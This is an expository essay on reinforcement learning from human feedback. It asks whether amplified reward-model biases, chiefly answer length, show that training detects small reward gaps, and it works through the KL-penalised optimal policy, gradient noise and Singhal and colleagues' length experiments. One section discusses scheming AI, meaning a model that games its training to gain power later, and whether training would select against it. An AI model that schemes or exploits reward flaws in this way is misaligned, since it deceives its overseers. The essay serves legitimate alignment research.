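# Amplified reward-model biases as evidence that reinforcement learning detects small reward differences

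## What does it mean for reinforcement learning to detect a small reward difference?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The trained model often shows some trait, such as long-windedness or agreement with the user, far more strongly than people's judgements seem to justify.

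*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect for length. One of its datasets, WebGPT, holds about 19,600 human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. Someone who always guessed that the rater chose the longer answer would be right 55.7% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. Yet training on these judgements increased the model's average answer length from 100 tokens (word pieces) to 230.

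The reward model favored longer responses only slightly more often than chance, but responses doubled in length after reinforcement learning. Perhaps reinforcement learning can detect small differences in reward if they are consistent, or perhaps length is just very easy to change. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what training responds to.

### The training pipeline

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the method into three steps. The first step trains a language model to follow instructions, usually by fine-tuning it on example answers. The resulting model is called the base policy. A policy is whatever chooses actions, which here is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

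The second step turns human choices into scores. Raters see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, typically a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number r for each response. The usual recipe follows the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

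Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Fitting the reward model adjusts its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions.

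In the third step the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable. The update follows the policy gradient:

$$\text{average of } A(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and the gradient ∇ is the direction to change the model's parameters to raise that probability. The advantage A is the response's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. The formula has no term for length, but if longer answers score above the baseline slightly more often than shorter ones, their probability rises. Longer answers can then become more likely on other prompts too, because the same parameters produce every response.

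Each update is noisy because it rests on a small sample of responses, in which a good answer may happen to be long or a bad one short. Lambert explains that subtracting a baseline reduces this noise without changing the average direction of the update. Singhal and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which the policy also gains nothing from moving beyond a set limit on one batch of responses.

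The last part of the pipeline is a restraint. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the whole objective as

$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the base policy's, and it is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient λ sets how heavily training penalizes this movement, so a small λ permits large changes. Singhal and colleagues used λ = 0.04 and ran 150 to 200 updates on batches of 64, or roughly 10,000 to 13,000 scored responses. Many developers who train reasoning models on tasks with checkable answers now drop the penalty.

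### Three senses of "small"

The reward gap δ for a trait is the average reward of responses with the trait minus the average reward of responses without it, on the same prompts. People who call a gap small may be judging it by any of three standards.

The most visible measure of a bias's size is the preference data. By this measure, a bias is small if raters favour the trait only slightly more often than chance, as they do with length (55.7%).

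The difference can also be measured on the reward scale. If raters had a 55.7% chance of choosing the longer answer in every comparison, the Bradley-Terry formula would turn that into a score difference of ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. Real comparisons vary more, and converting the overall percentage in this way can then give even the wrong sign. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that when the formula fits the raters' behaviour, the sign of the reward gap follows the average log-odds over pairs in which only one response has the trait. Log-odds give great weight to lopsided comparisons. Suppose ten responses with a trait are each compared with the same response without it. Nine of them win 60% of the time, and the tenth, which is terrible, wins 1% of the time. Raters then choose the response with the trait in 54% of comparisons, yet the average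 reward gap is about −0.09, which slightly favours the response without it.

Rewards also have no natural scale. Doubling every score and doubling λ leaves the best policy unchanged, so a gap of 0.23 is large or small only relative to something else, such as λ, and it is large when λ is 0.04.

A reward difference can also be measured against the spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt. This spread matters because a response gains probability by scoring higher than other responses to that prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, makes this comparison explicitly. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four responses in a group of eight score 0.51 and the other four score 0.49, their advantages are +1 and −1, the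 same as if the scores had been 10 and −10. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) describes the extreme case, groups of two, in which the division keeps only the sign of the reward difference and discards its size.

A reward gap that is large relative to the spread of rewards in one group of responses can be negligible in a group with more spread. If a share p of responses has the trait (its base rate, when the responses come from the base policy) and the reward gap is δ, the trait accounts for p(1−p)δ² of the variance in reward. When p is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the trait explains 1% of the variance if the rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and about 70% if the standard deviation is 0.12.

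The total spread of the rewards also affects how fast training goes. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time that policy-gradient training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount. This bound grows as the spread shrinks, and is ten times longer when the variance is a thousand times smaller. The proof assumes exact gradients, without sampling noise, but their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters also link low variance to slow training. Training can therefore be slow even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly, if it gives all the likely responses similar rewards.

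Different measures of the size of a bias can give very different results. The preference for length was small in the WebGPT data. But when Singhal and colleagues used the reward model trained on that data to score sets of eight responses to the same prompt, length and reward had an average correlation of 0.72. Squaring that figure suggests that length accounted for about half of the variation in reward within a set. Both results can hold because raters disagree with one another and sometimes choose almost at random, and a reward model cannot predict those choices. A weak pattern that it does learn can therefore account for much of the difference between its scores.

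### Resolution and the two readings

The resolution of a training run is the smallest reward gap that reliably shifts behaviour in the rewarded direction. "Reliably" excludes a shift that happens by chance in a single run. Resolution depends on the run's number of updates, sample sizes and λ, so there is no reason to expect one figure for reinforcement learning as a whole.

A reinforcement learning run may detect a small reward difference without amplifying it. Amplification is an increase in a trait that is large relative to the preference that caused it, but a run that detects a small difference may change the trait only slightly.

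*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) came close to testing resolution directly. Small language models wrote lists of invented words or of numbers, and a judge model scored each list. A prompt or fine-tuning gave the judge a favourite animal, and a matching run used a judge with a different favourite. The two judges rewarded nearly the same things, and the part due to the animals made up only 0.4–4% of their total effect. After 80 updates, the trained model's own preference had moved towards its judge's animal in 17 of the 46 set-ups that passed the initial checks, at a 5% false-discovery rate. In two set-ups, the researchers removed only the difference between the judges' scores, and the shift disappeared.

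So GRPO can detect a signal alongside a much larger one, but the shifts were slight. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several set-ups the animal the model named when asked hardly changed. In most of the 46, the researchers did not establish a shift. Kim and Choi attribute many of these failures to which lists the judge slightly preferred. The judge had to favour lists that become more probable as the model's preference for the animal increases, and often it favoured them too weakly or the effect did not build up.

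The larger, better-known cases, such as length, can be read in two ways. On the resolution reading, amplified biases show that training detects small, consistent reward gaps in general. A gap that keeps the same sign on most prompts pushes the policy in the same direction at every update, while chance errors push it in all directions and largely cancel. Length is one trait with such a gap, and other traits with one should be amplified too.

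On one interpretation, amplified biases show only that training exploits reward differences for traits that are easy to express. A trait is easier to express if it is already common in the policy's responses, incurs little KL penalty, takes little skill, and can be produced across all prompts by a single change. Length is easy to change on all four counts. Every response has a length, the base policy already varies it, and a general tendency to add another sentence works for almost any question.

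Both readings lead to the same prediction about length, so more evidence about length cannot easily show which is right. Their predictions differ for a small reward difference in a trait that is hard to express. Suppose a reward model slightly favours answers that point out the one real exception to a general rule. The policy seldom does this, it needs specific knowledge to do it, and the right exception differs from prompt to prompt. If reinforcement learning detects small reward differences, such answers should become more common in a run of ordinary length, though perhaps later than long answers do. If length was amplified because it is easy to express, a reward difference of the same size should produce little or no change in how often these answers appear.

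Shapira and colleagues show that, for a given reward gap and weak optimisation, the shift in a trait's frequency p scales with p(1−p). This factor is 0.25 for a trait in half of all responses and about 0.001 for a trait in one response per thousand. Someone who thinks reinforcement learning detects small reward differences can accept this and reply that a rare trait spreads slowly at first and then faster. The disagreement is over whether training lasts long enough for that to happen, and whether noise or the KL penalty stops the rise first.

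### Why the question matters for scheming

Interest in how small a reward difference training can detect comes partly from a debate about deceptive AI. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines a schemer as an AI that games its training specifically to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. It understands how its training works and aims for high reward because performing well now serves a goal beyond training. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is trained with standard methods, is goal-directed and somewhat better than human-level, and understands its situation.

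One argument against expecting schemers is that scheming takes extra reasoning. A schemer must reason from its distant goal to the conclusion that it should perform well today, and it must keep checking whether the moment to act has come. A model whose goal is simply to do the task needs neither step. The extra reasoning uses computation that could have earned reward, so training should favour models that do without it. But many of the people most worried about scheming expect the extra computation to be tiny. Carlsmith roughly estimates one part of it at 0.1% of the model's computation, and doubts that training is sensitive to differences of that size, which could easily be "in the noise".

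Amplified biases look like an answer to that doubt. If training can find a 55.7% preference and double the length of a model's answers, a fraction of a percent in performance may not be too small to matter. Set out in full, the inference has four premises:

1. The bias was small when training met it. The smallness has to hold on the scale that training responds to, which includes the spread of rewards within a prompt. A near-even split among raters is not enough to establish this, as the correlation of 0.72 between length and reward shows.

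2. Behaviour changed a lot. This takes a measurement of the base policy as well as of the trained one, since a trait that looks striking after training may have been common before it.

3. The reward gap caused the change. Policies also drift for other reasons. In Kim and Choi's experiments, the movement that the paired runs had in common varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the signal under study, which is why they needed the pairs. A trait can also rise because it keeps company with something else that earns reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a simulation in which reward depends on the quality of an action. Traits that merely correlate with reward become more common there, and traits that correlate negatively with it decline. Such a trait has a reward gap by the definition above, though the reward model may not respond to the trait at all.

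4. Training would treat other small gaps alike. Here the resolution reading and the cheapness reading collide. Someone can accept that a small gap caused the growth in length and still reject this premise, on the ground that leaving out a few steps of hidden reasoning may be a much harder change for training to find than writing another paragraph.

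## How can a small reward difference change behaviour a lot?

If the policy can take any form, the KL-penalised objective of RLHF has an exact solution, in which the relative probability of two responses depends exponentially on their reward difference divided by λ, the weight on the KL penalty. A small difference can therefore have a large effect when λ is small. But the solution doesn't account for noise, which determines how much training it takes to find the difference.

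### The best policy under a KL penalty

Consider the possible responses to one prompt. Shifting a little probability towards a higher-scoring response raises the average reward but also adds to the penalty, and each further shift costs more than the last. The best policy is the one at which no further shift helps. This happens when the quantity

$$r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

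is the same for every response y to the prompt x. Rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/λ) over the base policy's responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the best policy multiplies each response's base probability by exp(reward/λ) and then rescales. If one response scores λ higher than another, its relative probability goes up by a factor of about 2.7.

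*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula step by step with calculus. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Now take a trait that each response either has or lacks. Suppose that rewards have the same distribution in both groups, except that responses with the trait score δ higher. If a share p of the base policy's responses has the trait, the share p* under the best policy satisfies

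$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{\delta/\lambda}$$

The left side is the odds of the trait, meaning the probability of having it divided by the probability of lacking it. With a reward gap of δ = 0.1 and λ = 0.04, the odds rise by a factor of exp(2.5), or about 12.2. In the table, the reward gap stays at 0.1 and only λ changes.

| λ | Odds multiplied by | A trait at 10% goes to | A trait at 0.01% goes to |
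|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 10.9% | 0.011% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.027% |
| 0.04 | 12.2 | 57% | 0.12% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 94% | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 99.96% | 69% |

The same gap barely changes behaviour in the top row but almost completely determines it in the bottom row. A 55.7% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.23. At λ = 0.04, a constant gap of that size would multiply the odds by about 300.

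The two right-hand columns differ because the penalty depends on how much a probability changes relative to its starting value. At λ = 0.04, raising a trait from 10% to 57% of responses adds about 0.048 to the average reward and about 0.027 to the penalty. Raising a trait from 0.01% to 57% would add about 0.057 to the reward and about 0.18 to the penalty, so under the best policy the trait stays far below 57%.

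In this formula, a much rarer trait can still become common with a moderately weaker penalty. A trait with a reward gap of 0.1 reaches half of all responses at λ = 0.046 if it starts at 10%, and at λ = 0.011 if it starts at 0.01%. The starting rate is a thousand times lower in the second case, but the penalty is only about four times weaker. If training always reached the best policy, this would favour the resolution reading.

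Length varies continuously, so the calculation is slightly different. Suppose the base policy's response lengths follow a bell curve and reward rises linearly with length. If each extra standard deviation of length adds λ to the reward, the best policy's average length is one standard deviation above the base policy's. If it adds 2.5λ, the average is 2.5 standard deviations higher. A trait that already varies widely can therefore change a lot in absolute terms.

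### When the average gap is not enough

The odds formula assumes that the trait adds a constant to the reward. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result that holds for any bounded trait g and any pattern of rewards:

$$\text{average of } g \text{ under } \pi^* - \text{average of } g \text{ under } \pi_{\text{base}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(g,\, e^{r/\lambda}\right)}{Z}$$

The covariance is taken over the base policy's responses to one prompt, and it is positive when responses with more of the trait tend to have higher values of exp(r/λ). The proof starts from the average of g under the best policy, which is the base policy's average of g·exp(r/λ) divided by Z. Subtracting the base policy's average of g leaves the covariance of g and exp(r/λ), divided by Z.

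For a trait that is simply present or absent, the result becomes

$$p^* - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/λ) among responses with the trait, and m₀ is the same average among responses without it. Shapira and colleagues point out that if the base policy almost always behaves one way, p(1−p) is close to zero, which they say effectively eliminates amplification. That is true when the pressure is moderate, but the same result implies that the odds of the trait are multiplied by m₁/m₀. A large enough ratio therefore makes the trait common from any starting probability above zero, as the bottom row of the table shows.

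The exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards, so the gap in average reward can be misleading. Suppose rewards in each group follow a bell curve, with δ = 0.1 and λ = 0.04 as before. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for responses with the trait and 0.134 for those without it, the wider spread of the second group offsets its lower average, and the trait's frequency stays the same. With any greater difference in spread, the trait becomes rarer despite its higher average reward.

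Shapira and colleagues give a more extreme example. Every response with the trait scores 1. Most responses without it score 0, but a few score very high. If 1% of them score 3, the average gap is 0.97 in favour of the trait, and the best policy shows more of the trait whenever λ is above about 0.45. Below that value, the best policy favours the rare high-scoring responses so strongly that the trait declines. Lowering λ can therefore reverse the direction of a change as well as enlarge it.

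Under weak optimisation, where λ is large, these complications disappear. The shift is then approximately

$$p^* - p \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,\delta}{\lambda}$$

and only the average gap matters. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the covariance between trait and reward is positive on average across prompts, the trait becomes more common at every λ above some threshold. They don't say how high the threshold is, and the approximation fails quickly as λ falls. For a trait at 10% with δ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the approximate rise is 0.90 percentage points and the exact rise is 0.94. At λ = 0.04, the approximate rise is 22 points and the exact one is 47. For a trait that starts at 50%, the approximation gives an impossible final share of 112%.

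### Selection without training

Best-of-N sampling also amplifies traits, although it leaves the model unchanged. It draws N responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let U be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. That response beats N−1 random rivals with probability U to the power N−1, and Shapira and colleagues show that the average of a trait g changes by

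$$N \cdot \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

This formula contains no λ or reward scale, because only the ranking of responses matters. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, keeping the best of 1,000 responses raises the frequency of a trait with a reward gap of 0.1 from 10% to only about 13%. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the same gap has a much greater effect.

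Best-of-N and the exponential formula often give similar results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared them on pools of 8,192 responses per prompt. As the reward model's training data grew, the gain in a reference measure of quality followed the same mathematical curve with both methods.

The comparison with best-of-N also shows how far the first table assumes training can raise the reward. The table leaves out how much rewards vary for reasons unrelated to the trait. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy at λ = 0.04 has an average reward 25 standard deviations above the base policy's. The best of 1,000 responses is typically only about 3.2 standard deviations above average. Training can go further than that, because the policy changes between updates and produces responses it would hardly ever have given before, but it can't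 realistically reach 25 standard deviations.

A more useful rule follows from the same assumptions. If training raises the average reward by k standard deviations, it multiplies the odds of the trait by about

$$e^{k\delta/\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of rewards within each group. Suppose training gains three standard deviations. A gap one-tenth the size of σ then raises the odds by about 35%, while a gap of 0.8σ raises them elevenfold. A trait can thus go from 10% to more than half of responses in a realistic run, but only if its gap is a substantial part of the spread in rewards. This is why the strong correlation between length and reward within a prompt matters more than the near-even split among raters.

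### How noise hides a small gap

The formula for the best policy describes the result of training with unlimited time and perfect information. In practice, each update relies on a sample of responses that differ in many ways besides the trait.

To see the effect of noise, imagine a policy with one adjustable number, the log-odds of the trait, which it applies to every prompt. The average reward is a constant plus pδ. A small increase in the log-odds raises p at the rate p(1−p), so the expected gradient is

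$$p(1-p)\,\delta$$

The push is strongest when half of the responses have the trait. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) proves a related result for pass-or-fail rewards: the expected gradient signal from a question is largest when the model answers it correctly half the time.

Training has to estimate δ by comparing sampled responses that have the trait with sampled responses that lack it. With n responses in total and a reward standard deviation of σ within each group, the standard error of the estimate is

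$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

The next table applies this formula to an illustrative run with δ = 0.1, σ = 1 and 512 responses per step. It holds p fixed, although p would change in real training. The last column shows how many steps the gap takes to reach twice the standard error, a common threshold for telling a real effect from chance.

| Share of responses with the trait | Standard error after 1 step | Standard error after 100 steps | Steps until the gap is twice the error |
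|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.088 | 0.009 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.147 | 0.015 | 9 |
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.044 | 79 |
| 0.01% | 4.4 | 0.44 | about 7,800 |

For a trait that appears in 10% of responses, the error from a single step is 0.147, which is larger than the gap of 0.1, and about one step in four pushes the policy in the wrong direction. After 100 steps, the gap is nearly seven times the error. For a trait that appears in 0.01% of responses, the error after 100 steps is more than four times the gap, because about 95% of the steps contain no response with the trait and the whole run contains only about five. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* notes that a trait that appears in no response cannot become more common, however well it correlates with reward.

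The size of the gap matters even more than the rarity of the trait. A gap one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many responses to detect. For a trait that appears in 10% of responses, detecting a gap of 0.01 would take about 870 steps.

These figures are close to the scale of published experiments. *Trait Hitchhiking* trained a small model for 100 updates with 128 responses each, or 12,800 responses, and Singhal and colleagues used a similar number. Under the assumptions of the table, a run of that size has a standard error of about 0.03 for a trait at 10% and about 0.9 for a trait at 0.01%. Companies that train leading models can do far longer runs, so a gap too small to detect in one of these experiments could still affect a commercial model.

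*Drowning in Routine* (2026) measures noise with the signal-to-noise ratio, the expected update divided by its standard deviation. For the trait at 10%, this ratio is 0.68 for one step and 6.8 for 100 steps combined. *SPEED-RL* (2025) shows that when the ratio is close to zero, a single step is expected to bring almost no improvement. Many such steps can still add up if they point in the same direction.

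Real updates contain more noise than this calculation allows for. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) explains that a response's gradient adds up contributions from thousands of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with its reward. Rewarding a long answer also makes its particular words, examples and punctuation more likely. These accidental changes can interfere with one another and with the trait.

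### Why consistency matters

The effect of a steady reward difference grows in proportion to the number of training steps, while the total random error grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 steps, the effect is 100 times as large as after one step, but the error is only 10 times as large. This is the mathematical basis for the idea that reinforcement learning can detect a small reward difference in heavy noise.

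The argument applies to errors that average out to zero. *ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to rewards and proves that the noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged while increasing its variance. If the added noise varies as much as the original rewards, training needs about twice as many responses to detect the same gap. But most of a reward model's mistakes are not random in this sense, because the model usually gives the same response the same score every time. If it overrates a confident tone, it does so repeatedly. Such a mistake is itself a consistent reward gap, so more training makes it easier to exploit instead of averaging it out.

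The reward gap can also vary between prompts. For example, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement with a user's mistaken belief on only about 30–40% of the prompts they tested. If a trait raises reward by 0.1 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half, a policy that applies the same tendency everywhere gets no net push. If the trait raises reward by 0.1 on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 0.1 on the rest, the average gap is 0.04, and training needs about six times as many responses to detect it as it would for a uniform gap of 0.1.

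With λ = 0.04, the best policy that can tell the prompts apart raises the trait from 10% to 57% on prompts where it is rewarded, and lowers it from 10% to 0.9% on the others. The overall frequency rises from 10% to 29% even though the average reward gap is zero, because a trait that starts at 10% has much more room to rise than to fall. An overall increase in a trait therefore doesn't prove that the reward model scores it higher on average.

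To learn such a distinction, the policy needs enough evidence about each kind of prompt. A typical run samples only a few responses to each prompt. With eight responses and a trait that appears in 10% of responses, the standard error of the reward gap is about 1.2, twelve times the gap. Training can therefore detect a small gap only by pooling evidence across prompts. Pooling helps most when the same change in behaviour raises reward on almost every prompt. When the right change differs between prompts, the evidence is split among smaller groups, and the policy also has to learn which prompts belong to which group.

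*Physics of RL*, an essay that presents a toy model of training, gives a related reason why general traits can win. In this model, a general habit of reasoning about reward competes with behaviours that earn high reward without it. A habit that is rarer at the start can still dominate by the end if the training tasks are more varied, because training reinforces a general trait on every task where it works and a task-specific behaviour on only one.

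### When early luck decides the outcome

The noise table held p fixed, but in real training each update changes which responses the policy produces next, so early chance changes can compound. If a trait becomes rarer by chance, training includes fewer examples of it and so offers fewer chances to correct the mistake. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines these "rich-get-richer" dynamics and how they depend on a trait's starting rate.

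*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies this problem in a bandit, a simple setting in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options with noisy rewards. With two options, the signal-to-noise ratio in Lattimore's equations has the same form as the one above. Policy gradient works well in this case if the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is somewhat smaller than the reward gap between the options.

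With more options, the learning rate may need to be as small as the square of the gap. Lattimore's example has two good options that are nearly equal and many bad ones. Probability quickly moves from the bad options to the two good ones. Chance determines which of the two gets more, and the one that is ahead keeps gaining. By the time the bad options have almost no probability left, one of the good options has nearly all of it, and it may be the slightly worse one.

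Language models often face this kind of choice. Early in training, many responses are clearly bad, and the policy can improve a lot by avoiding them, but two styles of good answer may differ only slightly in reward. If the updates are too large, chance may decide which style survives before training has gathered enough evidence about the difference. The square of the gap falls from 0.01 for a gap of 0.1 to one millionth for a gap of 0.001, so very small gaps may call for extremely small updates. Lattimore's *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) extends the positive result to ordinary step-by-step updates, and suggests that the learning rate could safely increase once the better option has a clear lead.

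The effects of early luck need not be permanent. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that in a bandit, policy gradient eventually settles on the best option with any constant learning rate, though this can take a very long time. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gives a bound on the remaining error that is a hundred times larger when the gap is ten times smaller, and that also worsens if the best option ever becomes very unlikely. Lattimore reports that other researchers found a small flaw in the proof, which probably weakens the result slightly. These algorithms therefore have a smallest detectable gap only when the run is finite.

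### What the mathematics leaves open

The exponential formula assumes that training reaches the best policy, but the incentive to get there can be weak. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that any policy falls short of the best possible objective by exactly λ times its KL divergence from the best policy. In the example with δ = 0.1 and λ = 0.04, a policy that never changed would show the trait in 10% of responses instead of 57%, but lose only 0.02 on the objective. If other improvements are worth more, training may make them first and end before the trait's frequency has changed much.

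A trait's initial rarity also affects the training time needed much more strongly than it affects the best policy. In the earlier example of a policy that adjusts only the log-odds of one trait, now with no noise and no penalty, a trait that starts at 0.01% takes about 750 times as many steps to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%, because the push is proportional to p(1−p). In the formula for the best policy, a penalty four times weaker was enough to offset the same difference in rarity. Someone who looks only at the best policy will therefore expect rare traits to be amplified much more often than someone who looks at training time. Practical algorithms rescale their updates in ways that can change the figure of 750, but they still need to sample a trait before they can reinforce it.

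Speed and noise matter still more when developers drop the KL penalty. With λ at zero, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring responses, so even a tiny advantage would eventually determine which responses the policy gives. The length of the run, the size of the updates and the noise then determine which advantages training finds before it ends.

The formula also assumes that the policy can change the probability of each response independently. A language model cannot do this, because changing its parameters to alter the probability of one response also alters the probabilities of others.

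The formula uses only a trait's base rate and its rewards, so it leaves out how much skill the trait needs and how many prompts one change can apply to. Suppose 1% of a model's answers end with an unnecessary summary and 1% point out the one real exception to a general rule. If both traits have the same reward gap, the formula predicts the same increase for both. According to the reading that traits spread faster when they are easier to learn, the summaries will spread much faster. We can't tell from the mathematics of the best policy whether they do.

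## Was the length preference small when training began to exploit it?

Length is the most fully documented of the amplified biases. Singhal and colleagues measured it in the preference data, the reward models' scores and the trained policies' answers. The preference for longer answers was slight in the data but strong in the reward models, so it was no longer small when reinforcement learning began.

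### How the preference grew

The study used the language model Llama-7B and two datasets besides WebGPT. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange technical forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of assistant replies. A language model wrote both replies in each pair under different prompts, for example with an added instruction to be unhelpful, and the prompts, not human judges, determine which reply counts as preferred.

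| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| The same preference as a correlation | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Reward model's correlation with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |

The reward-model correlations again compare eight answers to the same prompt. The percentages need converting before they can be compared with these correlations. If length and the judgements behind the choices both follow bell curves, a percentage p corresponds to a correlation of

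$$\sin\left(\pi\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

On WebGPT, the correlation rose from 0.18 in the data to 0.72 in the reward model, before the policy had changed. On the other two datasets it rose by a factor of 1.7 or 1.8.

If length and reward both follow bell curves, a policy that raises reward by k standard deviations raises length by k times the correlation between the two, also in standard deviations. For the same gain in reward, a correlation of 0.18 would lengthen answers a quarter as much as one of 0.72. On this estimate, reward-model training accounts for about three quarters of the growth in length on WebGPT, and for 40–46% on the other two datasets.

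Some of this increase would happen with any good reward model, because its scores leave out the randomness in people's choices. The WebGPT reward model predicted 61.5% of held-out choices, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.35 with the raters' judgements. If a reward model of that accuracy weighted length exactly as the raters did, its scores would have a correlation with length of 0.18/0.35, or about 0.50. The same calculation gives about 0.50 for Stack and RLCD, where the reward models predicted 70% and 80% of choices. All three measured correlations are higher, though only slightly on Stack. The comparison is rough, because the correlations describe the base policies' answers, while the datasets contain answers from other sources.

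Compared with keeping the longest of eight answers from the base policy, PPO lengthened answers most on WebGPT, the dataset with the weakest preference for length. WebGPT answers averaged 230 tokens after PPO and 141 with selection. The two methods gave similar lengths on Stack (257 and 249), and PPO gave shorter answers than selection on RLCD (94 and 117).

Limits on answer length complicate these comparisons. The final test cut answers off at 256 tokens. Stack answers had reached that limit, and WebGPT answers, which averaged 230 tokens, were close to it. During PPO, the limit on WebGPT was only 156 tokens. The policy probably learned to write up to that limit, then kept going when the test allowed more. The 230-token average therefore doesn't show that the reward model preferred 230 tokens to 156.

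### Where the extra reward came from

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bin. The average gain within bins, weighted by the number of answers in each, estimates how much of the improvement is unrelated to length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
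| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share of the gain | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Non-length share with λ = 0.12 | 15% | 57% | 19% |
| Non-length share of the variance in reward | 48% | 70% | 55% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the improvement came from longer answers, and only 2% came from other features. The 2% figure is uncertain because PPO changed lengths so much that few length bins contained answers from both policies. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with λ raised from 0.04 to 0.12, which kept the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. The non-length share was still only 15%. Other features contributed more on Stack, possibly because answers there began close to the length limit.

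Under the formula for the best policy, independent sources of reward contribute to the gain in proportion to their variance. On WebGPT, features other than length account for about 48% of the variance (one minus the squared correlation), so they should have supplied about 48% of the gain. On all three datasets, training relied on length more than the formula predicts, which supports the view that training favours traits that are easy to express.

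The researchers tried to discourage length by subtracting a length penalty from the reward and, separately, by replacing overlong answers before each update. With each method, training failed to raise the reward on two of the three datasets. The policy apparently learned few other ways to raise the reward in such short runs, although the methods may also have made training less stable.

Singhal and colleagues also trained policies with length as the only reward. The reward rose until an answer reached a target length and fell beyond it. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, then compared the trained policies' answers with the base policy's.

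| Share of comparisons won against the base policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight base-policy answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Rewarding length alone produced almost the same improvement as using the learned reward model. But the longest of eight base answers did little better than chance on two datasets, so the annotators weren't simply choosing longer answers. Training on length may also change other traits. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to become more descriptive to write more.

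### Weakening the reward model's preference for length

If the reward model's preference makes answers longer, weakening that preference should reduce the growth. Singhal and colleagues tried three changes to reward-model training:

- Balancing discards pairs until the preferred answer is shorter as often as it is longer, and by similar amounts.
- Adding mismatched pairs trains the model to score an answer to the right question above an answer taken from a different question.
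- Training on uncertain pairs keeps about half of the data, chosen because an earlier reward model had low confidence on it.

| Dataset | Reward model | Correlation with length | Average length after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (100 before PPO) | Standard | 0.72 | 230 |
| | Uncertain pairs | 0.67 | 141 |
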